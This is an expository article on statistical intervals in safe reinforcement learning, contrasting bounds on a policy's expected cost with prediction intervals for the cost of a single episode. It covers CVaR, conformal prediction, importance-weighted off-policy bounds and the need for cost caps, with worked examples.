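# Prediction intervals for a single episode versus confidence intervals for a policy's expected cost

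## Episode costs, policy costs and the intervals that describe them

A prediction interval for a single episode and a confidence interval for a policy's expected cost both use records of past runs to estimate the harm or resource use that an automated decision-maker will cause. Both are written as two numbers with a percentage, but they describe different quantities, and a system can meet a safety limit on one quantity while breaking the same limit on the other.

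The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with systems acting over many steps to earn a reward. A *policy* is the rule such a system uses to choose its action in each state. An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete run of the policy from a starting state to the end. Steps can incur costs as well as rewards. The *cost* of an episode, C, is the total cost of its steps, and its *return* is the total reward. A limit on cost is called the *budget*, d. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car driving to a charging station, where the cost is the energy used on the trip and the budget is the charge in the battery.

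Even under a fixed policy, C varies from episode to episode because the starting state, the environment and sometimes the policy's own choices involve chance. A cost limit d therefore has to specify which feature of C it applies to. The usual formalism, the constrained Markov decision process, limits the average. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most d. They also want this constraint to hold at every episode while the system is still learning. This means that whichever policy runs in a given episode must have an expected cost of at most d, though the cost of that particular episode may still be higher. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* lists both the constraint on the average and one that limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds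 a threshold.

A separate complication is that the data may come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of episodes from one policy to find another with a high return and an acceptable expected cost. The policy that generated the episodes is the *behaviour policy*, and the policy to be certified is the *target policy*. *Off-policy evaluation* means judging the target policy from the behaviour policy's episodes. A *certificate* is a statement, backed by a statistical bound, that a policy meets its constraint.

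### The distribution of episode costs

The distribution function F(c) = P(C ≤ c), the share of episodes that cost c or less, fully describes a policy's cost. Four summaries of it matter here.

The *expected cost*, μ = E[C], is the average cost over all episodes the policy could produce. The same average for return is the policy's *value*, and a *start-state value* is the average return or cost over episodes that begin in a given state. The *exceedance probability* of a level c is P(C > c). The *cost quantile* q(u) is the smallest level c with F(c) ≥ u, so at least 95% of episodes cost no more than q(0.95). It follows that q(0.95) is at most d exactly when P(C > d) is at most 5%. *CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, is the average cost over a stated share of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.

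Two invented policies, both with a budget of 25, show how much these summaries can differ. Policy A has a low cost in nearly every episode and a very high cost in a rare few. Policy B often exceeds the budget by a moderate amount.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible costs | 10 (probability 0.98) or 1000 (probability 0.02) | 5 (probability 0.6) or 40 (probability 0.4) |
| Expected cost | 29.8 | 19 |
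| Probability of exceeding 25 | 2% | 40% |
| 95% cost quantile | 10 | 40 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 406 | 40 |

If the rule is that 95% of episodes must stay within 25, policy A passes easily and policy B fails badly. If the rule is that the average must stay within 25, policy A fails and policy B passes. Both would fail a limit of 25 on CVaR. The figures in the table are the policies' true values, not estimates, so no amount of data would remove the disagreement.

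The 406 needs some explanation, because costs that come in lumps make "the worst 5%" ambiguous. Only 2% of policy A's episodes cost 1000. Averaging the costs strictly above the 95% quantile gives 1000, which describes the worst 2%. Averaging the costs at or above the quantile takes in every episode, since none costs less than 10, and returns the plain mean of 29.8. An example in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) exposes the same breakdown, which occurs when the distribution function jumps past the stated level at the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, resolve it by splitting the lump. CVaR takes all the probability above the quantile, and then only as much of the lump at the quantile as it needs to fill up the stated share. For policy A that means 2 percentage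 points at a cost of 1000 and 3 at a cost of 10:

(0.02 × 1000 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 406.

In general, let α be the share in the tail (here 0.05) and m the average of the costs strictly above the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that

CVaR = λ q(1 − α) + (1 − λ) m, with λ = [F(q(1 − α)) − (1 − α)] / α.

Policy A has λ = 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. Policy B has no costs above its quantile of 40, so its CVaR is also 40. CVaR can also be written as an average of quantiles, a form that *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) derives for the low tail of returns. For the high tail of costs, this average is 1/α times the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1. CVaR is therefore never smaller than the quantile at the same level.

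### Confidence intervals, prediction intervals and tolerance bounds

In practice the cost distribution is unknown, so an engineer computes limits L and U from n recorded costs, C₁ to Cₙ. The three standard kinds of statistical interval differ in what these limits are meant to contain, and the clearest way to distinguish them is to ask what is random and what is fixed.

A *confidence interval* is about a fixed property of the policy, such as μ. The dataset is random, and so L and U are random too, but μ is a single number that would be the same whatever data came in. A 95% confidence interval satisfies

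P(L ≤ μ ≤ U) ≥ 0.95,

where the probability runs over datasets. If many teams each collected their own n episodes and applied the same recipe, at least 95% of their intervals would contain μ in the long run. The percentage belongs to the recipe. Any one finished interval either contains μ or does not.

With a *prediction interval* the target is random as well. It is about Cₙ₊₁, the cost of an episode that has not happened yet:

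P(L ≤ Cₙ₊₁ ≤ U) ≥ 0.95.

The probability here is over both the dataset and the future episode. If each of the many teams computed its interval, ran one more episode, and checked whether that episode's cost fell inside, at least 95% of the checks would succeed in the long run.

A *tolerance bound* keeps those two sources of chance separate, and so it carries two percentages. An upper bound U with 95% content and 99% confidence satisfies

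P( F(U) ≥ 0.95 ) ≥ 0.99.

F(U) is the share of all future episodes that cost no more than U. The outer probability is over datasets only, so at least 99% of teams, each with its own dataset, will get a U with F(U) of at least 0.95. Since F(U) is at least 0.95 exactly when U is at or above q(0.95), U is a 99% upper confidence bound on the 95% quantile, which is fixed.

In the electric car example, a fleet operator budgeting for a year's electricity needs a confidence interval for the mean energy per trip. A driver about to set out needs a prediction interval for the energy this trip will use, to judge whether the battery holds enough. A designer choosing a battery large enough for 95% of all trips needs a tolerance bound. Luko and Brown, in an overview for the standards body ASTM, also say that the choice of interval depends on its purpose and on the statistic of interest.

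### The normal formulas

The difference between the first two kinds of interval is easiest to see when costs are normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. The average of n independent costs has standard deviation σ/√n, so the 95% confidence interval for μ extends 1.96 σ/√n to either side of the sample average. The difference between the next episode's cost, Cₙ₊₁, and the sample average has variance σ² + σ²/n, where σ² comes from the episode itself and σ²/n from uncertainty about the mean. The 95% prediction interval for Cₙ₊₁ therefore extends 1.96 σ √(1 + 1/n) to either side of the sample average.

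When σ = 10, 100 episodes give a confidence interval for the mean with a half-width of 1.96 and a prediction interval for the next episode with a half-width of 19.7. With 10,000 episodes, the half-widths are 0.196 and 19.6. The hundredfold increase in data makes the confidence interval ten times narrower but barely changes the prediction interval, because almost all of the prediction interval's width comes from variation between episodes, which more data does not reduce.

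Prediction intervals are much wider than confidence intervals even in small samples. *Statistical Intervals Part 2* (Luko and Neubauer, 2011) gives an example of 22 observations with a mean of 13.71 and a standard deviation of 3.55. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 12.14 to 15.28. The corresponding prediction formula gives a range of about 6.2 to 21.3 for the 23rd observation, using 2.080 in place of 1.96 because the standard deviation is itself an estimate.

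These formulas assume a normal distribution. The assumption matters less for the interval for the mean as n grows, because the average of many independent costs tends towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the costs, provided their variance is finite. The cost of a single episode keeps its own distribution however large n is. Under policy A, each episode costs either 10 or 1000, and the standard deviation is about 139. Even with the mean and standard deviation known exactly, the normal formula gives a prediction interval from −242 to 301, which includes impossible negative costs and excludes 1000. The interval for the mean can also fail at moderate n. About 13% of datasets of 100 episodes from policy A contain no episode that costs 1000. The sample average is then 10 and the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width at 10, about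 a third of the true mean.

### Prediction from ranks alone

Conformal prediction gives prediction intervals without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) sets out the general theory. Split conformal prediction is the most relevant version here, and only the upper limit of its interval matters for a budget.

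In the simplest case the method needs nothing except the costs of n *calibration episodes*, the episodes set aside to fix the bound. Sort these costs from smallest to largest. For an error rate α, the upper bound U is the k-th smallest of them, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

that is, (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. With α = 0.05 and 100 calibration episodes, k is 96. With 19 episodes k is 19, and the bound is the largest cost on record. With fewer than 19, k is larger than n and the bound is infinite: the sample is too small to support any finite limit at that level.

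The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, which means that all orderings of the n + 1 costs, including the future one, are equally probable. Independent episodes of one policy in an unchanging environment satisfy it. If no two costs are equal, the future cost is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 in the combined list. It is at or below the k-th smallest calibration cost when its rank is k or lower, which happens with probability k/(n + 1). We choose k as the smallest whole number for which this fraction is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the probability. For example, with 19 calibration episodes and k = 19, the next cost exceeds the bound only if it is the largest of the 20 costs, which has probability at most 1/20. The argument uses only the ranks of the costs, so their size doesn't matter.

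Because the bound does not depend on the size of the costs above it, policy A usually passes against a budget of 25, while policy B almost always fails. With 100 calibration episodes from policy A, the 96th smallest cost is 10 unless five or more episodes cost 1000, so the bound is 10 in about 95% of datasets. For policy B, the bound is 40 in practically every dataset.

The ranks give *marginal coverage*, which means the 95% is an average over both the calibration data and the future episode, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress. It is not guaranteed for any particular calibration set. In roughly one set in 16,000, all 19 episodes of policy B cost 5, so the bound is 5 and 40% of future episodes will exceed it. Other sets offset this in the average because their bounds cover more than 95% of future costs. How widely coverage varies across datasets depends on n, and this variation distinguishes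 a conformal bound from a tolerance bound.

The bound can also adapt to the starting state. An engineer fits a model that predicts cost from the starting state, using episodes outside the calibration set, and ranks the calibration errors (actual cost minus predicted cost) instead of the costs. The upper bound for a new episode is its predicted cost plus the k-th smallest error. A poor model typically makes the bound loose, but the marginal guarantee still holds because the errors are still exchangeable. Coverage is still an average over starting states, so it may be lower in some states than in others.

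Exchangeability fails when the calibration episodes come from a behaviour policy and the future episode comes from a different target policy. High-cost episodes may be rare under one policy and common under the other, so the future episode's cost is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration costs. A valid bound then has to weight each episode by its likelihood ratio, which is the episode's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy.

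## The case for bounding a policy's expected cost

Most cost constraints limit expected cost, so the most direct way to certify one is to bound that expectation. A constrained Markov decision process requires the expected cost μ to be at most the limit d, and an engineer who shows this with 95% confidence has certified the constraint as written. Recent work on learning safe policies from logged data keeps this definition. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe a limit on expected cumulative cost as a common approach. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, count a policy as safe on a benchmark task when its mean cost is within the task's budget of 20 or 25. Vignola and colleagues prove that learning is safe with high probability over the randomness of the learning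 process, but the guarantee is still about expected cost.

Expected costs also add across episodes, so the expected total over N episodes is Nμ. If the episodes are independent and N is large, the actual total stays close to Nμ relative to its size. Suppose an operator runs policy A or policy B from the earlier table for 10,000 episodes, with a total budget of 250,000, or 25 per episode. Policy B has an expected total of 190,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,700, so an overrun is practically impossible. Policy A has an expected total of 298,000 and overruns the budget with a probability above 99.9%, although 98% of its episodes cost only 10. Quantiles do not add in this way. Policy A's 95% quantile is 10, and 10,000 times that is 100,000, about a third of the expected total. If one software fault makes many episodes costly at once, the episodes are not independent, and the actual total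 can be far from Nμ even though the expected total is unchanged.

A mean also ranks policies without further choices, whereas a ranking by quantile depends on the level chosen. Policy B is better at the 50% quantile (5 against 10), A at the 95% quantile (10 against 40), and B again at the 99% quantile (40 against 1000). *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing et al., 2026) uses a difference between two means to judge when an AI agent's actions need review. For a customer-service agent, one such comparison is between the expected outcome when a reviewer checks every proposed order cancellation and the expected outcome when nobody reviews anything.

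Finally, enough episodes will show whether μ is above or below the budget d, unless the two are exactly equal, because the confidence interval for the mean narrows in proportion to 1/√n. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a stated confidence matters in practice because nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying that it improves on current practice.

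### Reweighting another policy's episodes

The data can also be hard to get. In the hospital example, running the new policy to measure its cost exposes patients to the risk in question. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced a way to avoid this in multi-step problems, by computing a lower confidence bound on the target policy's expected return from the behaviour policy's episodes alone. The same steps, with some important changes, give an upper bound on expected cost.

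The first step is to compute each logged episode's likelihood ratio w. An episode's probability is a product of the environment's probabilities (for the starting state and each later state) and the policy's probabilities for the actions. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel. If π(a|s) is the target policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and β(a|s) is the behaviour policy's, then for an episode of T steps

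w = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)].

The engineer therefore needs the two policies' action probabilities but no model of the environment.

The second step is to multiply each episode's cost by its ratio and average the results. This average is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the target policy's mean cost. Writing P_π(τ) and P_β(τ) for the probabilities of an episode τ under the two policies, the expected weighted cost of a logged episode is

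Σ P_β(τ) × [P_π(τ) / P_β(τ)] × C(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) C(τ) = μ.

Suppose policy B is a one-step driving policy that takes a fast route costing 40 with probability 0.4 and a slow route costing 5 with probability 0.6. The log comes from a behaviour policy that takes the fast route only 4% of the time. A fast episode gets the weight 0.4/0.04 = 10 and a slow one 0.6/0.96 = 0.625, so the weighted costs are 400 and 3.125. Their mean under the behaviour policy is 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 3.125 = 19, which is policy B's expected cost. Without the weights, the mean would be 6.4.

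The derivation assumes that the behaviour policy has some chance of producing every episode that the target policy could produce. Otherwise the sum omits the costs of the missing episodes, and the average is too low. Thomas and colleagues show that a lower bound on return remains valid in this case. But an upper bound on cost may be too low, which is dangerous because the log has no record of the omitted costs.

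### From an average to a bound

The third step is to add a margin for sampling error, using a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. The simplest is Hoeffding's. If X₁ to Xₙ are independent values between 0 and r with mean μ, and X̄ is their average, then with probability at least 1 − δ

μ ≤ X̄ + r √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 episodes and 95% one-sided confidence, the margin is 3.87% of the range of possible costs. Suppose policy B has a sample mean of 19 over 1,000 episodes, and its costs are known to lie between 0 and 40. The margin is then about 1.5, so the upper bound on its expected cost is about 20.5, which is low enough to certify the policy against a budget of 25.

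Now suppose the sample mean is again 19, but it comes from 1,000 logged episodes with weights of up to 10. The weighted costs can be as high as 400, so the margin is ten times as large and the bound is about 34.5. Policy B is as safe as before, but this bound is too high to certify it. If the sample mean stayed at 19, it would take 67 episodes run under policy B to bring the bound down to 25, or about 6,660 logged episodes. Under Hoeffding's inequality, if the largest weight is ten times as large, it takes 100 times as much data to keep the same margin.

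Policy A has costs of up to 1000. Its sample mean over 1,000 of its own episodes is 29.8, which gives a bound of about 68.5. Policy A should fail, since its true mean is over the budget. But the margin added to the sample mean is 38.7, so a policy with the same possible costs would fail even if all 1,000 of its episodes had zero cost. It would need about 2,400 zero-cost episodes to pass.

A failed test therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe, but high-confidence methods of this type still withhold the policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh built the bound into a learning algorithm that returns a policy below a chosen performance level with probability at most δ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a similar test to language models. The algorithm picks a candidate model using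 one part of the data and computes an upper bound on unsafe behaviour from the other part. If the bound is too high, it returns "No Solution Found". The split matters because when a policy is chosen for its low cost on some episodes, its average cost on those episodes will tend to underestimate its expected cost. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts these high-probability guarantees with conformal methods such as conformal risk control, which limit an expected loss on average.

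### Tighter bounds

Thomas and colleagues found that Hoeffding's inequality gives bounds too loose to be useful for long episodes. In one test, they used 100,000 episodes of a simplified version of mountain car, a standard control task, with 20 steps per episode and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on the mean, which cannot be negative.

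Their remedy was to lower every weighted return above a threshold, such as 100, to that threshold, and then apply an inequality that uses the sample variance. Doing this cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the reduced values is also a lower bound on the true mean. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound, which was 0.154. An older method, which puts a confidence band around the whole distribution, gave 0.055. The approach still needed a lot of data when rewards were rare. In a simulator trained on a company's advertising data, it took 2 million episodes to show with 95% confidence that a new policy beat the old one. The expected number of clicks per user was 0.086 under the new policy and 0.0765 under the old one.

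Cutting high costs lowers the mean, so an upper bound on the lowered mean may be below the true mean, μ. Bounding savings instead avoids this problem. If no episode can cost more than D, an episode with cost C saves D − C relative to the worst case, and subtracting a lower bound on the mean saving from D gives an upper bound on μ. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reversal for one-step decisions, and its lower bound needs no cap on the weights. The reversal also handles missing episodes, because they add no savings to the average, which is the same as assuming that each of them costs D.

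Ryu and colleagues derive their bound from betting, the approach behind several of the tightest recent methods. To test whether the mean cost could be as high as some value m, they consider a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each episode that its cost will be below m. A stake λ multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(m − X), where X is the cost. If the true mean is m or more, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence at the 95% level that the mean is below m. The upper bound is the lowest m that the bets rule out. The range of possible costs matters only because it limits the stakes, which must never be large enough to make the wealth negative. The stakes can adapt to the variation seen so far, so a huge range that the observed costs don't fill loosens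 the bound less than it would under Hoeffding's inequality. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses betting for this reason, after finding that a simpler bound on weighted data includes a penalty proportional to the largest weight.

*STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) improved the method by recalculating the best stake at every step. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) gives an interval that is valid at every sample size and, with independent data, approaches the width of the normal formula's interval as n grows. Its validity does not require independence, only that each value has mean μ given the earlier ones. This is useful when engineers keep updating the behaviour policy while the log grows, because later episodes then depend on earlier ones, but each weighted cost still has mean μ.

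A different method gives a bound that is about as tight when the data are independent. Norbert Gaffke proposed it in 2005, and Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that it is valid. To find an upper bound on mean cost, the method adds one imaginary episode with the highest possible cost to the n real ones. It then gives all n + 1 episodes random weights that sum to 1, with every combination of weights equally likely, and computes the weighted average. After many repetitions, the bound is the 95th percentile of the averages. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides software that computes the resulting interval for discrete data.

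The table compares this bound with Hoeffding's at 95% one-sided confidence, for samples of 1,000 episodes in which each cost appears exactly as often as expected.

| Data | Highest possible value | Sample mean | Hoeffding bound | Gaffke bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B, own episodes | 40 | 19 | 20.5 | 19.9 |
| Policy B, logged episodes with weights up to 10 | 400 | 19 | 34.5 | 23.7 |
| Policy A, own episodes | 1000 | 29.8 | 68.5 | 38.6 |

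The better bound certifies policy B from the logged episodes, where Hoeffding's did not. Bounding the savings instead lowers the figure from 23.7 to 19.3, because nearly all the savings come from slow episodes, which make up most of this log. In simulations by Ming, Ramdas and colleagues for *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026), Gaffke's interval was always the shortest of those compared. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas found that their own interval was competitive with Gaffke's, and shorter for large enough n when they randomized the final threshold.

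Weights multiply over the steps of an episode, and no inequality removes this difficulty. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between two actions at random for 20 steps and the target policy always picks one particular action. About one logged episode in a million matches the target policy throughout and gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, while every other episode gets zero. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this growth with episode length the curse of horizon. It also notes that bounds based on variance help somewhat. The average weight is 1, so the average squared weight is at most the largest weight. These bounds therefore need data roughly in proportion to the largest weight, where Hoeffding's needs its square, but a factor of a million is still prohibitive.

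The usual alternative is to rely more on models. Doubly robust estimators predict outcomes with a fitted model and use weights to correct its errors. Some versions weight individual states and actions by how often each policy reaches them, instead of whole episodes. With this weighting, the smallest achievable variance grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of steps, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The standard guarantees for these estimators hold only for large samples and require the fitted parts to be accurate enough. For short episodes with known action probabilities, weighting whole episodes is the safer basis for a certificate because the bound holds at any sample size. For long episodes, it may give no usable bound. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes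 high-confidence off-policy evaluation as relatively underdeveloped.

### Why costs need a cap

All of the upper bounds above use a known limit on the cost of an episode, and any method would need some such restriction. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a bounded confidence interval for a mean is impossible without restricting the possible distributions, as Jang and Candès (2024) recount in *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression*. This is because two distributions can be almost indistinguishable in data and still have means that are arbitrarily far apart.

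Suppose one policy's episodes always cost 10, while another's cost 10 except for one in a million, which costs some enormous amount K. A sample of 1,000 episodes from the second policy contains only 10s with probability 99.9%. If a method gives a finite upper bound U for such a sample, K can be large enough to put the second policy's mean, roughly 10 + K/1,000,000, above U. The method is then wrong at least 99.9% of the time for that policy, although it was supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. To meet that limit for every K, the method must give an infinite bound whenever all the sampled episodes cost 10, which is always the case for the first policy. A larger sample does not help, because the costly episode can be rarer still.

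The normal formula has this problem too, because no sample size makes it accurate for every distribution with finite variance. Quantiles avoid it, since a one-in-a-million cost hardly affects the 95% quantile, however large that cost is.

A cap on cost solves the problem, but the bound then depends on the cap. If all 1,000 episodes cost 10 and no episode can cost more than 1,000, Gaffke's bound on the mean is about 13. If the cap is a million, the same data give a bound of about 3,000, and the engineer would need about 200,000 episodes without an incident to lower the bound to 25. Sometimes the cap follows from the task. An electric car cannot use more energy on one charge than its battery holds, and an episode of at most 20 steps with a cost of at most 2 per step cannot cost more than 40. For harms such as injuries or financial losses, the cap is a judgement about the worst that could happen,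 and a certificate based on too low a cap may be worthless.

A lower bound on the mean of a non-negative quantity doesn't require a known maximum, because overlooked high values can only raise the true mean. Extreme values are therefore less of a concern when bounding expected return from below than when bounding expected cost from above.

### When a good average hides bad episodes

The main objection to bounding expected cost is that a policy's average can be within budget while individual episodes are not. Policy B's average is within budget, but 40% of its episodes exceed it. A policy that costs 5 in nearly every episode and a million in one out of 100,000 has a mean of about 15, so it also meets a budget of 25. Keswani and colleagues note that a limit on expected cost bounds violations in aggregate but does not directly address those at individual states. Haroon and Fleming judge a policy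 by its mean cost but call a logged episode unsafe when its own cost exceeds the budget, so a policy they count as safe may still produce unsafe episodes. For this reason, *Safety by Design* (2026) replaces the expected-cost constraint with a requirement that the realised cost stay below a threshold with high probability.

Defenders of the mean can reply that these objections concern the choice of cost function. To limit how often episodes exceed 25, we can define a new cost that is 1 when C > 25 and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability that C exceeds 25. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses this fact in its bounds on threshold violations. The framework in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) also lets the user define undesirable behaviour, with the expected number of collisions as one example. The 0-or-1 cost is never more than 1, so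 the problem with caps disappears. All the methods for bounding means still apply, including likelihood ratios.

The reply works well when the engineer can say in advance what counts as a breach. Suppose the rule is that at most 5% of episodes may exceed 25. If 20 of policy A's 1,000 episodes exceed it, Gaffke's bound on the exceedance probability is 2.9%, which is low enough to certify the policy. Hoeffding's bound is 5.9%, which is too high. Policy B fails by a wide margin. But the new cost is the same for an episode at 26 as for one at 1,000, so policy A passes despite its rare, very high-cost episodes. The engineer can account for their severity by keeping the original limit on the mean as a second constraint and testing each constraint at 97.5% confidence, so that the chance of an error in either test is at most 5%. Neither policy satisfies both constraints.

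## The case for predicting the cost of the next episode

An expected cost is an average over many episodes, but the people a policy affects often go through only one. Policy B has an expected cost of 19, yet each of its episodes costs either 5 or 40. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) object that most off-policy evaluation estimates only the average outcome, which leaves out how much outcomes vary and how the policy would do for a particular user. They predict a range for the individual outcome instead. They study contextual bandits, single-step decision problems in which the policy observes some context, such as a user's history, takes one action and receives one outcome.

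*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) extends the argument to decisions over several steps. Its examples are a patient who will follow a treatment plan and a visitor to a website with a new recommendation strategy. An average over all patients hides the differences between them. A start-state value accounts for those differences but not for chance. Suppose every patient with the same starting state faces policy B's costs. A doctor could know that the average is exactly 19 and still not know that the next patient has a 40% chance of a cost of 40.

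The argument is stronger when outcomes are heavy-tailed, because a few extreme values can then dominate the average. Zhang and colleagues used data from a short-video company that shows users a pop-up recommending its search function. The number of searches per user afterwards was highly heavy-tailed. Heavy tails also make the mean hard to bound without a known cap on cost, whereas a conformal bound doesn't need such a cap.

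Engineers can also check prediction intervals directly. An episode's cost is known once the episode ends, so they can set some episodes aside and count how many have costs inside the interval. If the true coverage is 90%, the share among 1,000 held-out episodes will usually be within 2 percentage points of that. A policy's mean cost can only be estimated, however many episodes are run, so outside a simulator engineers have no direct way to count how often confidence intervals contain it.

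Zhang and colleagues ran such a check on the search data, which came from an online experiment with two million daily active users. They used half of the data to learn a policy for choosing who sees the pop-up. They split the other half into ten parts, built intervals from nine and measured coverage on the tenth, rotating through all ten. Four versions of their method covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of outcomes, against a nominal level of 90%. Such a check is less direct when the policy changes, because the held-out users also followed the behaviour policy. Estimating the target policy's coverage from them requires likelihood ratios or a selection of matching users, so wrong action probabilities could distort both the interval and the check. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they knew the behaviour policy.

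### Weighting episodes from another policy

Ordinary conformal prediction can set the bound too low when the log comes from another policy. In the driving example, the behaviour policy takes the costly fast route in 4% of episodes, and policy B takes it in 40%. If the behaviour policy's log has 1,000 episodes, 40 of them fast, the ordinary 95% bound is the 951st smallest cost, which is 5. Under policy B, only 60% of episodes cost 5 or less. The rank argument fails because the future episode is ten times as likely to be fast as any logged one.

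Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to repair the argument with likelihood ratios. Imagine that someone mixes the n logged episodes with the future one and hides which is which. The probability that episode i is the future one is proportional to the probability that the target policy produced it and the behaviour policy produced all the others:

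P_π(τᵢ) × ∏_{j≠i} P_β(τⱼ) = wᵢ × ∏_j P_β(τⱼ).

The product on the right is the same for every i, so it cancels, and the probability is

pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ₊₁).

If the two policies are the same, every weight is 1 and every episode has probability 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. Otherwise, episodes that are more typical of the target policy get higher probabilities. The upper bound is the 95% quantile of the distribution that gives each of the n + 1 costs its probability pᵢ. The future cost is at or below this bound with probability at least 95%.

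The future cost, one of the n + 1 costs, is still unknown, so the method sets it to infinity. This does not affect whether the quantile covers the true future cost. If the true cost is above the quantile, replacing it with infinity leaves the quantile unchanged, so the quantile still fails to cover it. If the true cost is at or below the quantile, the replacement can only raise the quantile or leave it unchanged, so the quantile still covers the true cost.

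Suppose five calibration episodes have costs of 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 and weights of 2, 2, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and the future episode has a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 6.

| Cost | Weight | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.875 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.917 |
| Infinity (future episode) | 0.5 | 0.083 | 1 |

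The 80% upper bound is 12, the first cost at which the running total reaches 0.8. Without weights, each of the six entries would have a probability of one sixth, and the bound would be 30. The weighted bound is lower because low-cost episodes are more common under the target policy. The 95% bound is infinite because the five recorded costs account for only 91.7% of the probability.

In practice, the future episode's weight is unknown before it runs, because it depends on what the target policy will do. Taufiq and colleagues therefore test a grid of candidate outcomes. They give each candidate the weight an episode with that context and outcome would have, and keep it in the prediction set if it passes. A simpler and more cautious option is to use the largest weight any episode could have, which can only raise the bound. If that weight is 2 in the example above, the recorded costs account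 for only 73% of the probability, so even the 80% bound is infinite.

Large weights therefore require more data. Fast episodes in the driving log have a weight of 10, and the weights of n logged episodes add up to about n. When the method tests a cost of 40, it puts a probability of about 10/(n + 10) at infinity. This probability falls to 5% at about 190 logged episodes, whereas 19 of policy B's own episodes are enough for a finite 95% bound. With the full log of 1,000 episodes, the weighted bound is 40, the correct value. The curse of horizon remains, though, and in the earlier example of 20 steps with two actions each, the log would need about 20 million episodes to give a finite 95% bound.

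Uneven weights also make coverage vary more from one dataset to another. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of episodes is (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², which is about 229 for the 1,000 driving episodes. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, after changing the mix of test conditions. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the measurements on average, and weighted ones covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more across trials for the weighted intervals than for the ordinary ones, but no more than for ordinary intervals built from the effective number of measurements.

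Zhang and colleagues select episodes instead of weighting all of them. At each step, they draw an action with probability proportional to π(a|s)/β(a|s), and they keep the episode only if every draw matches the logged action. For each starting state, the kept episodes have the same distribution of outcomes as under the target policy, and a weight corrects the mix of starting states. However, the number of kept episodes falls exponentially with the number of steps.

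*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) extends the approach from single totals to the joint paths of several agents, such as racing cars, when one or more of them change policy.

### When the weights are only estimates

The guarantee above assumes exact weights. An engineer who has recorded the behaviour policy's action probabilities can compute the ratio for each logged episode exactly. Without that record, the ratios are estimates, and the guaranteed coverage falls. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, with estimated weights ŵ scaled to average 1, coverage is at least

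1 − α − ½ E_β|ŵ − w|.

The last term, half the average absolute error of the weights, is the total variation distance between the target policy's true distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

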